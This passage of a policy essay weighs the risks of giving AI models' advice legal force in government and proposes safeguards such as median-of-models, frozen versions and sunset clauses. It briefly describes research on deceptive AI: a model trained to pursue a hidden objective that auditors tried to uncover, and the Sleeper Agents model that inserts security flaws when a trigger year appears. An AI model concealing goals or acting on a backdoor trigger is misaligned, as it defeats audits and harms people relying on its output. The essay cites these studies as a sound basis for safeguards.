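The Pentagon could stop using Claude because no law required it to continue. If a statute had required it to follow Claude's advice, Congress would have had to change the law first, and Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position. A law that gives AI advice legal force should therefore specify the tests a model must pass and let officials change suppliers.

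The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque to inspect like a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If the lawyers are right, that is a reason not to give binding force to any company's model, not just Anthropic's.

### The opposite fear

A president who doesn't want a company to shape official advice may want to shape it himself. In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma a model must not favour. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can meet the order's transparency requirement by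 disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. If a company breaks these rules and an agency ends its contract as a result, the company may have to pay for removing the model.

The order responds to a real problem. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most scored left of centre. A government can reasonably refuse to buy biased advice. But the officials who enforce the order also decide what counts as neutral, and there is no agreed measure of neutrality on subjects such as race or climate policy. Developers who want federal contracts therefore have a reason to guess what the current administration wants to hear.

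This would matter more if the advice had legal force. A president who could cancel a contract over a model's alleged slant would have much the same control over its advice as the health secretary gained over vaccine advice by replacing the advisers. Taking control from developers therefore doesn't make the advice independent if the incumbent gains that control.

### Replies to the argument

The first reply is that competition limits developers' power. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, so a developer that abuses its position can lose it. But competition improves advice only if the buyer wants accuracy. Bond sellers used competition among the rating agencies to get better ratings, and a minister could similarly switch to a model that agrees with her.

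*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the argument further. A developer can't withdraw or alter a copy that a government already holds. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but that would matter little for advice on pensions or road safety. Any slant from training would remain in the copy, but many outside researchers could look for it.

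Audits can find such slants if the auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. The researchers had planted the aim for the teams to find, so a company determined to conceal one might hide it better.

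Defenders of AI advice can also point out that voters don't control human experts either. Few citizens could name a Federal Reserve governor or a member of a NICE committee, and none can vote one out. A model is in one respect easier to check than a committee, because an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times and change only the name of the company that would benefit. But a committee's members have different employers and can contradict one another in public, whereas one developer's model may give every ministry advice with the same slant. The comparison with human experts is a good answer to anyone who would ban AI advice while keeping independent agencies, but it doesn't justify giving a single company's model more force than those agencies have.

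### Which safeguards would help

The law could limit each developer's power by using the middle recommendation from several independent models. Suppose three developers' models recommend 4, 5 and 6 for some standard, so the law uses 5. If the developer whose model said 6 changes it to 10, the result is still 5. If the developer whose model said 4 changes it to 10, the result rises only to 6. A single developer can't push the result outside the range of the other two, whereas an average of the three would have no such limit. This method works best for numbers, and it fails if the models share a slant, as Rozado's results suggest they may.

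A law could give force only to a fixed version of a model, so that any update would need a public decision. American regulators already use this safeguard for private technical codes. When a federal agency writes a code into a regulation, only the edition it approved has legal force until it adopts a later one. The drawback, as the D.C. Circuit's remark about amber suggests, is that a frozen model gradually becomes out of date. Freezing also can't remove a flaw that is already there. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. A test that mentioned only 2023 would have missed the flaws.

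Publishing an AI system's standing instructions takes little effort and makes crude interference easier to spot. xAI began publishing Grok's after the May 2025 episode. Readers still need a way to confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use, and the instructions don't show how the system was trained.

In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model whose weights and training data anyone can inspect. A publicly run model removes the developer's commercial interest, but it leaves the government in charge of its own adviser. A body independent of ministers would need to run it, which may be hard to arrange in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

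If one accountable official can reject a recommendation by publishing an explanation, a developer can't force through anything the official recognises as harmful. This is probably the strongest single protection against a developer, but it gives up much of the force that was meant to restrain leaders. It also does little when the leader likes the developer's slant, or when recommendations arrive too fast for anyone to read. A legislature could reduce the risk of a leader accepting slanted advice by letting opposition members demand a vote on a recommendation the minister has accepted.

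A model's legal force could end on a set date, as a base closure commission's authority did. Legislators would then have to review the model's record and compare it with its rivals before renewing its mandate. But if benefit payments would stop when the mandate lapsed, legislators would renew it on almost any terms, which is the danger Romer and Rosenthal saw in compulsory reauthorization. If the model instead went back to giving advice while officials kept making payments, legislators would be free to let the mandate lapse.
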